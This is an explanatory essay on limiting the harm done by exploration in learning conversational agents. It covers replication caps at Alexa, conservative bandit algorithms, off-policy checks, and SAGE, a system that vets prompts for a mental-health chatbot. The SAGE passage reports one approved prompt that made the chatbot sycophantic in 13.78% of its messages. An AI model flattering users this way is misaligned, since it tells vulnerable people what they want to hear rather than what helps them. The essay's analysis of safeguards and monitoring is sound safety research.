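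A second application recommended help articles to Windows users before they had typed anything. A model cut about 3,000 candidates to at most 18 before any random choice, so more than 99% had no chance of appearing in a given situation. This method also excludes actions, but it does so by estimated relevance, so nobody has to read 3,000 articles for every situation. It protects users from a harmful article only if the article's estimated relevance is too low for it to be shortlisted.

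### Weighted draws and fixed seeds

The first version drew actions uniformly, and its logs had the small effective sample size calculated earlier. The team could not switch directly to softmax because the retrieval components scored candidates on different scales. So they ranked the candidates, always putting the existing rule-based choice first, and gave each rank a fixed weight. With weights u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ and three legal actions, the second-ranked action has probability u₂/(u₁ + u₂ + u₃).

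In the running example, the weights might be 1,000 for the greedy reply, 5 for the second, 3 for the third and 0.1 for each of the remaining 17. About 1% of decisions still go to another reply, as with ε = 0.01. The agent sends the dangerous reply about 1,000 times a day if it is among the last 17, compared with 5,000 under a uniform draw, but about 50,000 times a day if it ranks second. Weighting by rank is therefore safer than a uniform draw only where the harmful replies rank low, and advice to keep charging a swelling battery could easily rank high in a search for "battery charging".

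The Microsoft team used weighted draws to get better estimates, and the estimates did improve. They recommend replacing the hand-set weights with a learned policy's scores once that policy is good enough to become the default.

Random draws also confused customers who repeated a question and expected the same answer. The team fixed this by computing the random seed from the customer's identifier and the text of the query. A customer who repeats the same words then gets the same draw, unless the policy or the candidates have changed. The drawback is that a customer who gets a bad reply has to reword the question to get a new draw.

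The method needs distinct identifiers. At one point, the identifier became empty for a large part of the traffic, and the team's offline estimates stopped matching the live results. Everyone with an empty identifier who typed the same query would have had the same draw, so one unlucky draw could have affected all of them. The team added statistical tests to detect this kind of failure.

Karampatziakis and colleagues report that, in their experience, the effect of safe and controlled exploration on business metrics was "indistinguishable from statistical fluctuations", but that careless exploration can easily make these metrics worse. They give no figures for the size of the effect. To detect the running example's drop from 70% to 69.88% reliably, a standard test would need about 2.3 million survey answers in each group, and most of Microsoft's customers did not answer the survey. The same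 fluctuations would hide the 5,000 dangerous actions a day.

The best defence of the Microsoft result is that the business rules and candidate selection had already removed the worst actions, so less harm could have gone unnoticed in the average. This is plausible for a system that chooses among support articles and scripts that people wrote in advance.

### Capping change in a voice assistant

Microsoft's team also trained each new policy to stay close to the old one, for statistical reasons. They found that this could increase the effective sample size fivefold with little effect on the average reward. Researchers in Amazon's Alexa group made staying close to the old policy a requirement in its own right.

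They worked on skill routing, in which a voice assistant transcribes a spoken request, generates several interpretations, and chooses both an interpretation and a skill, the program that will respond. "Get some Cheeto puffs" could go to the shopping skill or to one that answers general questions. The action set is the list of interpretation-skill pairs for the request, and the reward combines several signals of customer satisfaction.

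Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, capped departures with a random gate. They trained one model to maximise reward and another to copy the existing behaviour. If the first model replicates the old policy at a rate κ for some type of request, and the designers want at least κ*, the gate sends the request to the copy with probability

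(κ* − κ)/(1 − κ)

or zero if κ is already high enough. For example, if the reward model replicates the old policy at 95% and the target is 99%, the copy handles 80% of requests. The combined rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99.

This assumes a perfect copy. If the copy matches the old policy only 98% of the time, the combined rate falls to 97.4%. *Data Augmentation for Improving Tail-traffic Robustness in Skill-routing for Dialogue Systems* (2023) therefore treats the copy's accuracy as crucial to this design and aims to improve it for rare requests, where an overall average would hide poor performance.

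Before each release, the system estimated the new policy's reward and behaviour from logs and stopped the release if the results fell outside limits set by experts. In a live test with about 6 million customers, four successive weekly models generally improved the reward. The fourth did worse than the third, as the off-policy estimates had predicted, but the drop was within the experts' limits, so the release went ahead.

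These models departed from the baseline in about 2% of decisions. They chose something other than their own top-scoring action in only 0.13% to 0.28% of decisions, so random draws explain at most about a seventh of the departures. The rest happened because the new model scored a different skill highest. Some of these changes were improvements, such as sending the request for Cheeto puffs to shopping, and others were mistakes, such as sending "what is the best song in the world" to a music search. In a system like this, reducing ε would have little effect on how often users meet unfamiliar behaviour. Kachuee and Lee accordingly use "exploration" to mean any change from the current policy, which is broader than epsilon-greedy's random draws.

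### Different limits for shopping and trivia

Kachuee and Lee replaced the gate with limits that the policy learns to respect during training. Designers set a minimum and maximum replication rate for each domain, or type of request. Kachuee and Lee tested three sets of limits. In the most detailed set, the rate had to be at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications, 80% to 95% for knowledge questions, 90% to 97% for music, and at least 98% for everything else. The maximum forces the policy to try something new. With a maximum of 95%, it has to change at least one knowledge decision in twenty.

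The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever a limit is broken. For a request in domain k, the policy minimises

loss + wₖ × max(0, minimum − R) + vₖ × max(0, R − maximum)

where wₖ and vₖ are positive weights. If R is 0.97 for a shopping request, it is 0.02 below the minimum. With a weight of 1, this adds 0.02 to the loss, and the policy will accept it in return for a slightly larger reward. With a weight of 100 it adds 2, and the policy has a strong reason to move back towards its old behaviour.

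Choosing the weights is difficult because a single constant can be too weak in one domain and too strong in another. A common alternative keeps raising the weights as long as any violation remains, but its results depended heavily on how fast it raised them. Kachuee and Lee's training process instead adjusts the weights by making a trial update to a copy of the policy and measuring, on fresh data, how the update affects violations in each domain. The constrained methods took two to three times as much computation as unconstrained training.

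They tested this offline on about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains. Without limits, the estimated reward was 89.45%.

| Limits | Estimated reward | Fewer violations, all requests | Fewer violations, domains weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% everywhere | 88.94% | 76% | 76% |
| 99% in three critical domains, 98% elsewhere | 88.94% | 80% | 61% |
| Separate ranges for each type of domain | 88.41% | 90% | 78% |

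Estimated reward was between half a percentage point and one percentage point lower with the limits. The reduction shown in the second and third rows is smaller when every domain counts equally, which suggests that the method worked less well in domains with little traffic.

Kachuee and Lee then compared their method with the earlier gate in two week-long live phases. Each phase had about 6 million customers, half of them served by the existing system as a control group. Both methods aimed for 99% replication everywhere. The gate achieved 98.13% and the new method 99.11%, with 38% fewer violations. The gate's reward was about the same as its control group's, while the new method's was 0.19% higher than its control group's. That gain was statistically significant but small, even by the standards of the Alexa researchers, who consider 1% a significant improvement in such a highly tuned system.

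The two methods ran in different weeks, each against its own control group, so some of the difference in their results may be due to timing. The live test used the same 99% limit for every domain, so it didn't test separate limits for shopping and knowledge.

### The violations that remain

The original constraint applies to every request, which would make it a per-decision limit, but the penalty only discourages violations on average. If its weight is low enough, a large gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation in shopping. In the offline test with a 99% limit everywhere, there were still about a quarter as many violations as without any limits. In the live test, the new method's average of 99.11% was above the limit, but individual requests could still fall below it.

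A system can enforce the cap exactly, at the time it responds. For each request, it calculates the replication rate R from both policies' probabilities. If R is below 0.99, it follows the new policy with probability 0.01/(1 − R) and otherwise follows the old policy itself, rather than a trained copy. With R = 0.9, it follows the new policy 10% of the time, and the combined policy replicates the old one at exactly 99%.

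Gating requires running two policies for every request. Kachuee and Lee also object that a model trained without the limits may use its few permitted changes badly. But gating can be combined with penalties during training. The penalties steer the policy towards some changes over others, and the gate blocks the violations that remain.

### Harm within the permitted margin

More seriously, even with perfect enforcement, the replication rate treats a switch between two good songs the same as a switch from the right medicine reminder to none. It also doesn't count harm that the old policy already causes. If the old policy sends the dangerous reply 5,000 times a day, a new policy that does the same replicates it perfectly.

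The replication rate does bound the additional harm. If each action harms the user with some probability, a policy with a replication rate of R can raise the overall probability of harm by at most 1 − R. At 99%, this means at most one more harmed user per hundred decisions. The bound doesn't depend on knowing which actions are harmful, so it is useful when nobody knows. But over ten million decisions, it allows the 100,000 additional dangerous actions calculated at the start. It also covers only one decision at a time, and a changed reply can affect the rest of the conversation.

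*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes how limits on averages miss serious failures in narrow types of request, especially where the recorded reward is unreliable. When users reported such a failure, engineers would quickly write a rule that stopped the learned policy from handling those requests. This rule is also an exclusion, but it is added after the harm has happened. When a new policy was deployed, the rule could stop matching the right requests, and the failure could return.

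Their remedy is to keep the reported cases and replay them against every new policy before release. For each failed case, the system estimates the probability that the policy makes the mistake and the probability that the request goes to the policy rather than to a hand-written rule. If these are 99% and 60%, the request goes to the policy and the policy makes the mistake at least 59% of the time. If this minimum is above a set threshold, the system blocks the release and engineers repair the rule.

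The researchers had about 50 examples from 10 to 15 incidents. Training on two-thirds of them corrected about 70% of the failures in the training set and all of those in the held-out third, and a live comparison found no significant change in average reward. Amazon deployed the method. It covers only known failures, so it can stop the dangerous battery advice from recurring, but the first users to receive that advice would still have to report it.

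Another approach is to limit how much each action's probability can increase, so that actions that were very rare under a safe old policy remain rare. Suppose the old policy sends a dangerous reply once in 100,000 decisions. A 99% replication cap lets the new policy send it about a thousand times as often. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the new probability at a multiple β of the old one, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. With β = 3, the new policy sends the dangerous reply around three times in 100,000 decisions, or somewhat more after rescaling.

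They also derive β from a limit on harm, so designers don't have to guess it. The method starts with logged decisions from a safe policy, each marked with the harm that followed. It reweights these decisions to estimate how much harm the new policy would cause at a small value of β, and adds a margin for the worst possible next case. It then tries larger values until the estimate exceeds the limit. In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80% of an unrestricted policy's proposals soon broke the constraints. Moderate limits controlled violations and slightly improved the results, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.

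This comes closer to what users need than a replication rate does. The guarantee requires a policy that already meets the harm limit, a record of harms, and a stable mix of requests. It also includes a term for how much β would change if one record were different. Most importantly, it holds on average over requests and over the data used to choose β, so it does not show that a particular reply is safe for a particular user.

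### Replies that nobody has read

NJFun's designers could check every prompt, and Microsoft's editors had a finite stock of articles and scripts. A language model writes new text each time, so staff can't check everything it might say in advance. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that combines several smaller chat models. Staff can decide which models to include, but excluding a model to prevent one sentence also excludes everything else it might write. A departure cap has a similar weakness, because two policies can choose the same model with the same probability and still produce different advice.

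Staff can vet a chatbot's system prompts instead of its individual replies. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new system prompts. Clinical experts reviewed every proposal before it was used with anyone, and one to three approved prompts were then tested against the current one for about 48 hours. Each user kept the same prompt throughout a cycle, so the random choice was made once per user per cycle, not at every turn.

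A separate check scored the chatbot's messages for safety violations, such as poor handling of suicide risk, and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A prompt that did worse on either could not become the default, however much it raised the share of users who returned the next day, which was the main metric. Live monitoring could also switch off a prompt automatically if the handling of crises got worse.

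Over eight cycles, next-day return rose by an estimated 13%, after correcting for the bias from always picking the apparent winner. Under the prompts that became the default, at most 0.04% of the messages checked contained safety violations. But clinical review can miss a lot. In the fourth cycle, the experts approved a prompt that asked for shorter replies. It produced sycophantic messages 13.78% of the time, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt, though its rate of safety violations was slightly lower. The check kept it from becoming the default, but only after users randomly assigned to it had talked to it in the live test.

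## Staying close to a baseline: conservative bandits

A conservative bandit limits how much reward an agent can lose by exploring, whereas a departure cap limits only how often a new policy behaves differently from the old one. The agent compares its total reward so far with what an existing baseline policy would have received, and it explores only while the shortfall stays within an agreed fraction of the baseline's total.

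Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, formulated this limit for a fictional company that wants to try new landing pages but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Write μ0 for the baseline's mean reward, α for the fraction the company can afford to lose, and μ(aₛ) for the mean reward of the action taken at decision s. The limit is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t, for every t

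After every decision, the agent's total reward so far must not be far below the baseline's, so it cannot lose heavily at the start and catch up later. But because the limit applies to the total, earlier gains can offset later losses.

The exploration budget is the left side minus the right side. Suppose the baseline satisfies half of all customers (μ0 = 0.5) and α is 0.1, so the agent has to average at least 0.45 per decision. Each baseline play then adds 0.05 to the budget. A worthless action, with a mean reward of 0, subtracts 0.45, which takes nine baseline plays to offset. An action with a mean of 0.4 takes only one, and an action with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the budget. Offsetting a worthless action takes (1 − α)/α baseline plays, whatever μ0 is, so lowering α to 0.01 raises the number from nine to 99.

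### Checking the budget before each try

The agent does not know the true means, so it cannot calculate its real budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with a pessimistic estimate. At each decision it does the following:

1. For every alternative to the baseline, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound. These are the average reward so far plus or minus √(ψ/N), where N is the number of tries and ψ is a slowly growing factor, chosen so that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound never goes below 0.
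2. It picks the action with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It adds up μ0 for every past baseline play and the current lower bound for every past play of an alternative. It then adds the candidate's lower bound and subtracts (1 − α)μ0 for each decision, including this one.
4. If the result is at least 0, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

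At the start every alternative has a lower bound of 0, so the agent assumes each will earn nothing. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it plays the baseline nine times, tries an alternative on the tenth decision, and repeats this cycle until the evidence lifts some lower bound above 0. With the tighter of the two formulas for ψ that Wu and colleagues give, and the settings of their simulation, an alternative that averages 0.6 needs about 48 plays before its lower bound rises above 0, and about 790 before the bound passes 0.45 and further plays stop drawing on the estimated budget. The agent also revalues its past plays whenever a bound changes, so a rise in an action's lower bound restores some of the budget that earlier plays of that action used.

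### What the limit costs in regret

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the limit at every decision and its regret over n decisions is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0)

Here K is the number of alternatives, excluding the baseline, and L is the value of ψ after n tries. In the simpler formula, L = 2 ln(Kn³/δ), so L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB already has regret of the order of the first term. The second term is the extra regret caused by the limit, and halving α doubles it.

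A cruder approach plays the baseline until the budget could cover the worst-case regret of all later rounds, and then starts to learn. This multiplies the main term by 1/(αμ0), a factor of 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds to it.

No algorithm can avoid the extra regret altogether. If an algorithm meets the limit for all possible means of the alternatives, its regret for some of those means is at least of order K/(αμ0) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This holds for any μ0 that is not too close to 0 or 1, even if the algorithm has to meet the limit only at the last decision. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

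In the simulation, the baseline had a mean of 0.5, one alternative had a mean of 0.6 and three had means of 0.4. Wu and colleagues tested different values of α in runs of 10,000 decisions, then fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of decisions. They averaged each result over about 4,000 runs. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and only slightly worse when it had to learn the baseline's mean, μ0, during the run. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the limit in early rounds because it constrains only the final total.

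The theorem's bound is much higher than these results. For this simulation, with 10,000 decisions and α = 0.1, the explicit version of the second term is about 5,400, while an agent that never explored would lose only 1,000. The formula therefore describes how the loss scales with α and K, but it is little help in predicting the size of the loss in practice.

The simulated problem also had no action that could do serious damage. Choosing uniformly at random among the five actions gives an average of 0.46, above the floor of 0.45, so an agent that only explored would have met the limit in expectation.

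### How much randomness the limit allows

The same arithmetic gives a maximum ε. If the greedy action is at least as good as the baseline and rewards cannot be negative, an epsilon-greedy agent earns at least (1 − ε)μ0 per decision in expectation. Any ε up to α then meets the limit in expectation at every decision, and therefore in total. A company willing to accept an expected reward 10% below the baseline could randomise 10% of its decisions.

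The result depends on the greedy action being truly as good as the baseline, which an agent with little data cannot confirm. The limit also holds only in expectation. If the first decision is a random draw that picks an action that yields no reward, the agent immediately breaks Wu and colleagues' limit, because its total reward is 0 and the floor is 0.45. It can avoid this by running the budget check before every random draw.

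Random actions usually earn some reward, which permits even more of them. In the running example, the greedy reply gets a yes 70% of the time and a uniform draw 58%. If the greedy reply is the baseline and α has a strict limit of 0.01, the agent may lose 0.007 per decision. Each random draw loses 0.12 on average, so ε can be as high as 5.8%. That is nearly six times the rate in the example, and it produces about 29,000 dangerous actions a day.

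The picture changes if the reward includes the harm. Suppose a random action can do harm of size H, recorded as a reward of −H. In the worst case every random draw does so, and the limit requires

(1 − ε)μ0 − εH ≥ (1 − α)μ0, so ε ≤ αμ0/(μ0 + H)

With μ0 = 0.5, α = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the largest allowed ε is 0.05/1,000.5, or about 0.00005, so the agent can make at most about one random draw in 20,000 decisions. If only one of the 20 replies is harmful and the others are at worst worthless, ε can be about 0.001.

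Either way, at ten million decisions a day the agent harms about 500 people, because the limit lets it lose 500,000 units of reward a day and each harm uses up 1,000. Recording each harm as a loss of reward still permits some harm, whatever finite loss is assigned. If the agent finds a better greedy action, with a mean reward of 0.6, it can lose three times as much reward and may harm 1,500 people a day.

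The agent can also save its budget and use it all at once. After a day of ten million baseline plays, it has 500,000 units, enough for 1.1 million worthless actions in a row. Every user could then get a useless reply for almost three hours without the agent breaching the constraint. A per-decision limit prevents this. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses one, requiring each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's.

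### Learning across different customers

Wu and colleagues' agent keeps one average reward per action, but a support agent's baseline does better on some messages than on others. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the method to this case in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. They assume that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of features describing the context and the action, with the same unknown weights for every context and action. The agent can then use a click after one message to help estimate rewards for similar messages.

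The agent keeps a confidence set of all the weights that are plausible given its data. It takes the candidate that LinUCB would choose and finds the weights in the set that give the lowest total reward for this play and its earlier exploratory plays. It plays the candidate only if the limit holds even under those weights. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the agent plays the baseline only a finite number of times, so the regret caused by the limit stops growing.

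The experiment used 100 artificial actions, with the tenth best as the baseline, and averaged 1,000 runs. The method never broke the limit in the first 1,000 decisions, whereas ordinary LinUCB broke it in a significant share of them, especially for small α. The rewards were linear in the features, as the method assumes, but this is unlikely to be true of customers' messages.

### Less caution than the first methods

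The original algorithms often play the baseline for far longer than the limit requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) traced this to two causes. The algorithms use lower confidence bounds to estimate the rewards of past plays, even though the agent has already observed those rewards. They also switch to the baseline if the top candidate fails the check, even when another promising action would pass.

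Garcelon and colleagues' version checks actions against the baseline using the rewards received, minus a margin for luck, and takes the most promising action that passes. They generated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where their advantage over Conservative UCB was smallest. Regret on that problem was still more than 51% lower. Changing only the check reduced regret by 43%, and changing only how the action is chosen reduced it by 12%.

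They also considered checking the limit only at fixed intervals, as a manager might. This reduces the reward lost while learning but gives early users less protection. If the check comes after 10,000 decisions, with μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the agent can give its first 1,000 customers worthless replies and still pass by using the baseline for the other 9,000.

The wrapper in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) can be used with any bandit algorithm, including epsilon-greedy. Before each exploratory play, it assumes that the next reward will be 0 and permits the play only if the total reward so far would still meet the limit. The guarantee therefore covers the reward the agent actually receives, not an expected value, and has no probability δ of failing.

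The guarantee holds with certainty only if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline always gives the same known reward. Du and colleagues can relax the second condition, requiring only that the baseline's reward stay within a known range above 0. Yes/no clicks don't meet even the relaxed condition, because the baseline sometimes gets a no, which is a reward of 0. If an action could also bring a reward of −1,000, the wrapper would have to assume −1,000 each time, and the agent would need 20,009 baseline plays before every try. That is one try in 20,010 plays, the same rate that the formula for ε gives. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) likewise warns that a conservative wrapper's assumptions need checking before anyone relies on its guarantee in a new setting.

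When μ0 is uncertain, the agent has to estimate both sides of the comparison. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows how this can make the agent reject harmless actions. Suppose the candidate action is identical to the baseline, whose mean is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent compares the candidate's lowest possible mean with 90% of the baseline's highest, it calculates a loss of 0.14 (0.4 − 0.54). But the two means are equal, so the candidate adds 10% of that mean to the budget, which is at least 0.04.

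Cheng's method bounds the difference directly. In simulations with 20 varied past observations and a 5% limit, this reduced the share of decisions that fell back on the baseline from 88% to 19%. Re-estimating the whole history as new data arrived reduced it to 0.5%. When all 20 past observations came from the baseline, bounding the difference reduced the share only from 94% to 92%, and re-estimation reduced it only to 12%, because the agent had learned little about other options from repeated baseline plays. Cheng does not claim that the method would still work if conditions drifted or the assumptions about noise were wrong.

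Some chatbots show two answers and ask which is better. The older check fails here because a comparison shows only the difference between two answers, not how good either one is. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, prove that an agent using the older check can keep losing reward at a constant rate. They score each answer by its chance of beating the best one available, and their limit counts only the better of the two answers shown. Any pair that includes the baseline's answer is therefore safe by definition, so the agent can show an informative second answer beside it and keep learning even when its budget has run out.

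This may be enough for a customer who wants one good answer. But if the other answer is the dangerous battery advice, the pair still counts as equal to the baseline under the limit, even though the customer may follow the wrong one. The agent stops showing an answer as the partner once the comparisons show that it is inferior, but by then some customers have already seen it.

### Waiting for evidence from the logs

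*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents the Safe Exploration Algorithm, which trains a new policy on logged data while the baseline keeps serving users, instead of limiting individual tries. The algorithm switches to the new policy only when it can confirm from the logs that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The system estimates the new policy's mean reward with the standard off-policy estimator, which averages

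r × (new policy's probability of the logged action)/p

over the logged decisions, where r is the reward and p is the probability with which the deployed policy chose the action. It then puts a confidence interval around the estimate. When the lower end of the new policy's interval reaches the upper end of the deployed policy's interval, the new policy takes over and starts collecting its own data. The method works with neural networks as well as linear models, and it avoids the heavy computation that kept Jagerman and colleagues from running Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm on their datasets.

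The intervals can take a long time to shrink. In the running example at ε = 0.01, each reply other than the greedy one has a probability of 0.0005. Suppose the new policy disagrees with the old one in half of all situations and gets a yes 70% of the time. By Jagerman and colleagues' formula, the system needs about 55 million logged decisions to estimate that 70% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The large service logs that many in under six days, but a service with 1,000 ten-turn conversations a day would need 15 years. If the log also records severe harms as −1,000, the margin for extreme values alone requires 1.7 billion decisions.

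Jagerman and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated feedback on three text-classification and three document-ranking datasets. It never fell below the baseline. In the classification tests with noisy feedback, where a correct label earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, epsilon-greedy did significantly worse than the baseline on one dataset. The other unrestricted methods the researchers could run at least matched the baseline in classification, perhaps because these methods all started from the baseline's weights.

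In ranking with near-random clicks, the safe algorithm never switched policies. This kept it from falling below the baseline on one dataset, as an unrestricted learner did, but on the other two it missed improvements that unrestricted learners found. A variant that compared only the estimates, without confidence intervals, was equally safe in every test and often learned faster. The tests therefore do not show that the intervals were necessary, though tests on a harsher problem might.

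The proof has two gaps that matter for live users. First, it bounds the probability of a bad switch at any given time, at 10% with the settings Jagerman and colleagues used, but not over a whole run in which the system checks after every decision. Second, it assumes the baseline's actions are always "without risk", but the method needs a baseline that randomises, or its logs would contain nothing to learn from. In the classification experiments, the baseline randomised with epsilon-greedy, so the actions assumed to be safe included random ones.

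### Actions the logs do not contain

Off-policy evaluation cannot assess an action that the old policy never took. Suppose the shop's agent has always sent the tracking link, which satisfies 60% of customers, and a new policy would hand half of all customers over to a human. Every logged action is a link with p = 1, and the new policy would send the link with probability 0.5. The estimate is the average of 0.5 × r, which is 0.30.

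The estimate stays at 0.30 whether the handover satisfies nobody or everybody, although the new policy's true success rate is 0.30 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. This is because the estimator treats every untried action as if its reward were 0. If rewards cannot be negative, that is pessimistic, and the Safe Exploration Algorithm will not switch. It is optimistic if actions can do harm. For example, if the untried action has an average reward of −10, the true mean is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.7, but the estimate is still 0.30.

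A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions. It would give 0.60 here, which in effect assumes that the untried action is exactly as good as the link. The problem is visible in the average weight, which should be close to 1 when the logs cover everything the new policy does. Here it is 0.5, because the logs contain no data on half of the new policy's choices.

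More data from the same policy does not help. After sending a billion links, the agent would have an almost exact estimate of the link's success rate but still no data on the handover. A linear model can produce an estimate for an untried action from features it shares with others, but Kazerouni and colleagues point out that baseline data may determine the weights only in a limited subspace, that is, for combinations of features found in the baseline's own actions. Outside that subspace, the agent needs exploratory actions, a trial with staff, or a person's judgement, which Microsoft's team used for newly permitted actions.

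Actions with only a few tries are nearly as hard to judge. If the agent has tried a reply 2,000 times without recording any severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence. If each severe harm is valued at −1,000, a reply with that rate would lose an average of 1.5 units per use, which is more than any yes could offset.

### A language-model agent without the limit

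Conservative bandits suit agents that add a small learning component to a large fixed model well, because the unmodified model can serve as the baseline. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such component, FABLE, in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*. For each request, FABLE decides how much of the conversation the agent should use, whether the agent should verify or ask for missing information, and whether it should answer directly, concisely or with more guidance. It learns each user's preferences separately, using Thompson sampling.

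The FABLE paper cites conservative bandits but does not cap the total loss relative to the unmodified agent. FABLE relies instead on excluding actions, and the surrounding system must supply a list of permitted ones before each decision. FABLE also starts from a fixed default score for every action and learns how far the user's preferences depart from it, which favours the usual behaviour at first. The regret guarantee compares FABLE with the best permitted action, and a learner can satisfy it while performing much worse than the unmodified agent early on.

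On a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, FABLE completed 62.5% of tasks after learning, and the unmodified agent completed 60.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.6 to +7.9 percentage points. Jin, Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand to call FABLE no worse than the unmodified agent only if the lower end was above −2 points, so the result did not meet their criterion. A limit of 10% below the unmodified agent's rate would be easier to meet, since it puts the floor at 54.7%. But these figures describe the policy after learning had stopped, and a conservative limit also applies during learning.

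Each learning phase had only 20 tasks. If FABLE ran Conservative UCB's check separately for each user with α = 0.1, it could explore on the tenth task and again on the twentieth. Pooling the budget over many users would allow much faster learning, but some users could then receive several bad replies in a row, offset by good replies to other users.

### What the guarantee assumes

Conservative methods put a real limit on lost reward. For that to limit harm to the people in the conversations, five things have to be true:

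- The baseline must be acceptable and its reward must be known or possible to estimate. Like a departure cap, a conservative limit allows a new policy to repeat any harm the baseline already does. Estimating a μ0 of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 10,000 ratings, and more if it differs between types of request.
- Rewards must be bounded and must capture harm. With a floor of 0.45, dangerous advice that 70% of users like adds 0.25 to the budget each time.
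- Conditions must be stable. Averages over the whole history react slowly, as in Mendelson and Tadmor's example, so an action that averaged 0.6 over 1,000 tries and then becomes worthless can cost the agent 90 units of budget before its average falls to the baseline's 0.5. Wu and colleagues also give a version that checks the rewards actually received and allows the alternatives to change arbitrarily. The baseline must still pay a fixed amount, and the cost of the limit grows with 1/(αμ0)², a factor of 400 in the example instead of 20.
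- Losses must be recoverable. The budget treats a bad reply as repaid once enough good ones have followed, and it treats each decision as separate. Actions with lasting effects need methods for conservative exploration over many steps.
- Losses must be of a kind that may be summed over users. With a 10% limit, nine customers who get the usual service pay for a tenth who gets nothing, and the mathematics takes it for granted that this is a fair exchange.

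## Why the baseline of a conversational agent is hard to know

A conservative limit measures every loss against the baseline policy, so it protects users only as well as the designers know that baseline. Knowing the baseline can mean knowing its average reward, that this reward measures what matters to users, or that the baseline treats users acceptably. A shop may know precisely that 70% of customers click yes under its current chatbot, but not how many of them got their parcels, or that the chatbot tells a few of them each day to keep charging a swelling battery.

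### Learning an average that stays the same

Wu and colleagues first assume that the baseline's mean, μ0, is known, which they consider reasonable if the company has used its default action for a long time. They then show that Conservative UCB also works when μ0 is unknown. The agent puts a confidence interval around μ0, as it does for the means of the alternatives, and uses the upper end to set the floor in its budget check.

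Not knowing μ0 has no effect in the early rounds, because the nine baseline plays before each try are the same for any μ0. It matters only once the lower bound for some alternative rises above 0, and even then the effect is small. The regret bound keeps its form, but the main term that the limit adds has a factor of 7 instead of 6. For the problem that Wu and colleagues simulated, this raises the term from about 5,400 to about 6,300.

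*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar result for a per-decision limit. When the baseline's reward is unknown, the regret bound is larger by a constant factor of (2 − α)², or about 3.6 when α is 0.1, but the agent still needs a lower bound on that reward.

These results may explain why later papers readily make this assumption. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) takes the baseline's rewards as known, "for example from historical data", and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* does too. But historical data help only if they still describe the present. Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the baseline's mean reward is fixed. The linear methods let the baseline's reward vary between messages, but they assume that the weights linking messages to rewards stay fixed.

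### When the average moves

Microsoft's support bot had to handle new products, software updates that caused new problems, and support articles that editors kept rewriting. Suppose an agent has learned that its baseline satisfies 50% of customers, which puts the floor at 45% under a 10% limit. Then an update breaks many people's printers, and the baseline's old scripts satisfy only 40%. If the agent checks its budget against the rewards it receives, each baseline play now subtracts 0.05 from the budget instead of adding it, so the agent stops exploring just when customers need new answers. Conservative UCB with a fixed μ0 has the opposite problem, because it keeps crediting 0.5 for every baseline play even after the drop.

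A floor of 45% can also be too low if the baseline improves. If better articles would let the baseline satisfy 60% of customers, that floor would allow the agent to lose a quarter of the baseline's reward instead of a tenth.

A company can track such changes by keeping some users on the baseline permanently. In the running example, with ten million decisions a day, a 1% control group provides 100,000 baseline decisions a day. If every user gave feedback, the standard error for a 50% success rate would be about 0.16 percentage points. A service with 10,000 decisions a day would get only 100 from its control group, and the standard error would be 5 percentage points, as large as the entire loss the limit permits.

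Off-policy evaluation can't replace the control group here. Karampatziakis and colleagues warn that it cannot predict changes in the environment.

Sometimes a company replaces the baseline. Microsoft's team updated its policy on a regular schedule, such as once a day. If each version may score 1% below the one before it and then becomes the next baseline, 30 updates can lower the average reward by 26% without breaking the limit. Comparing every version with the original prevents this drift, but the company has to keep running an old system for a control group or rely on old figures from different customers with different problems.

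### Customers who do not answer

After giving its final answer, Microsoft's bot asked customers whether the solution had helped. Most didn't respond, and Karampatziakis and colleagues say it is unclear whether the responses were missing at random.

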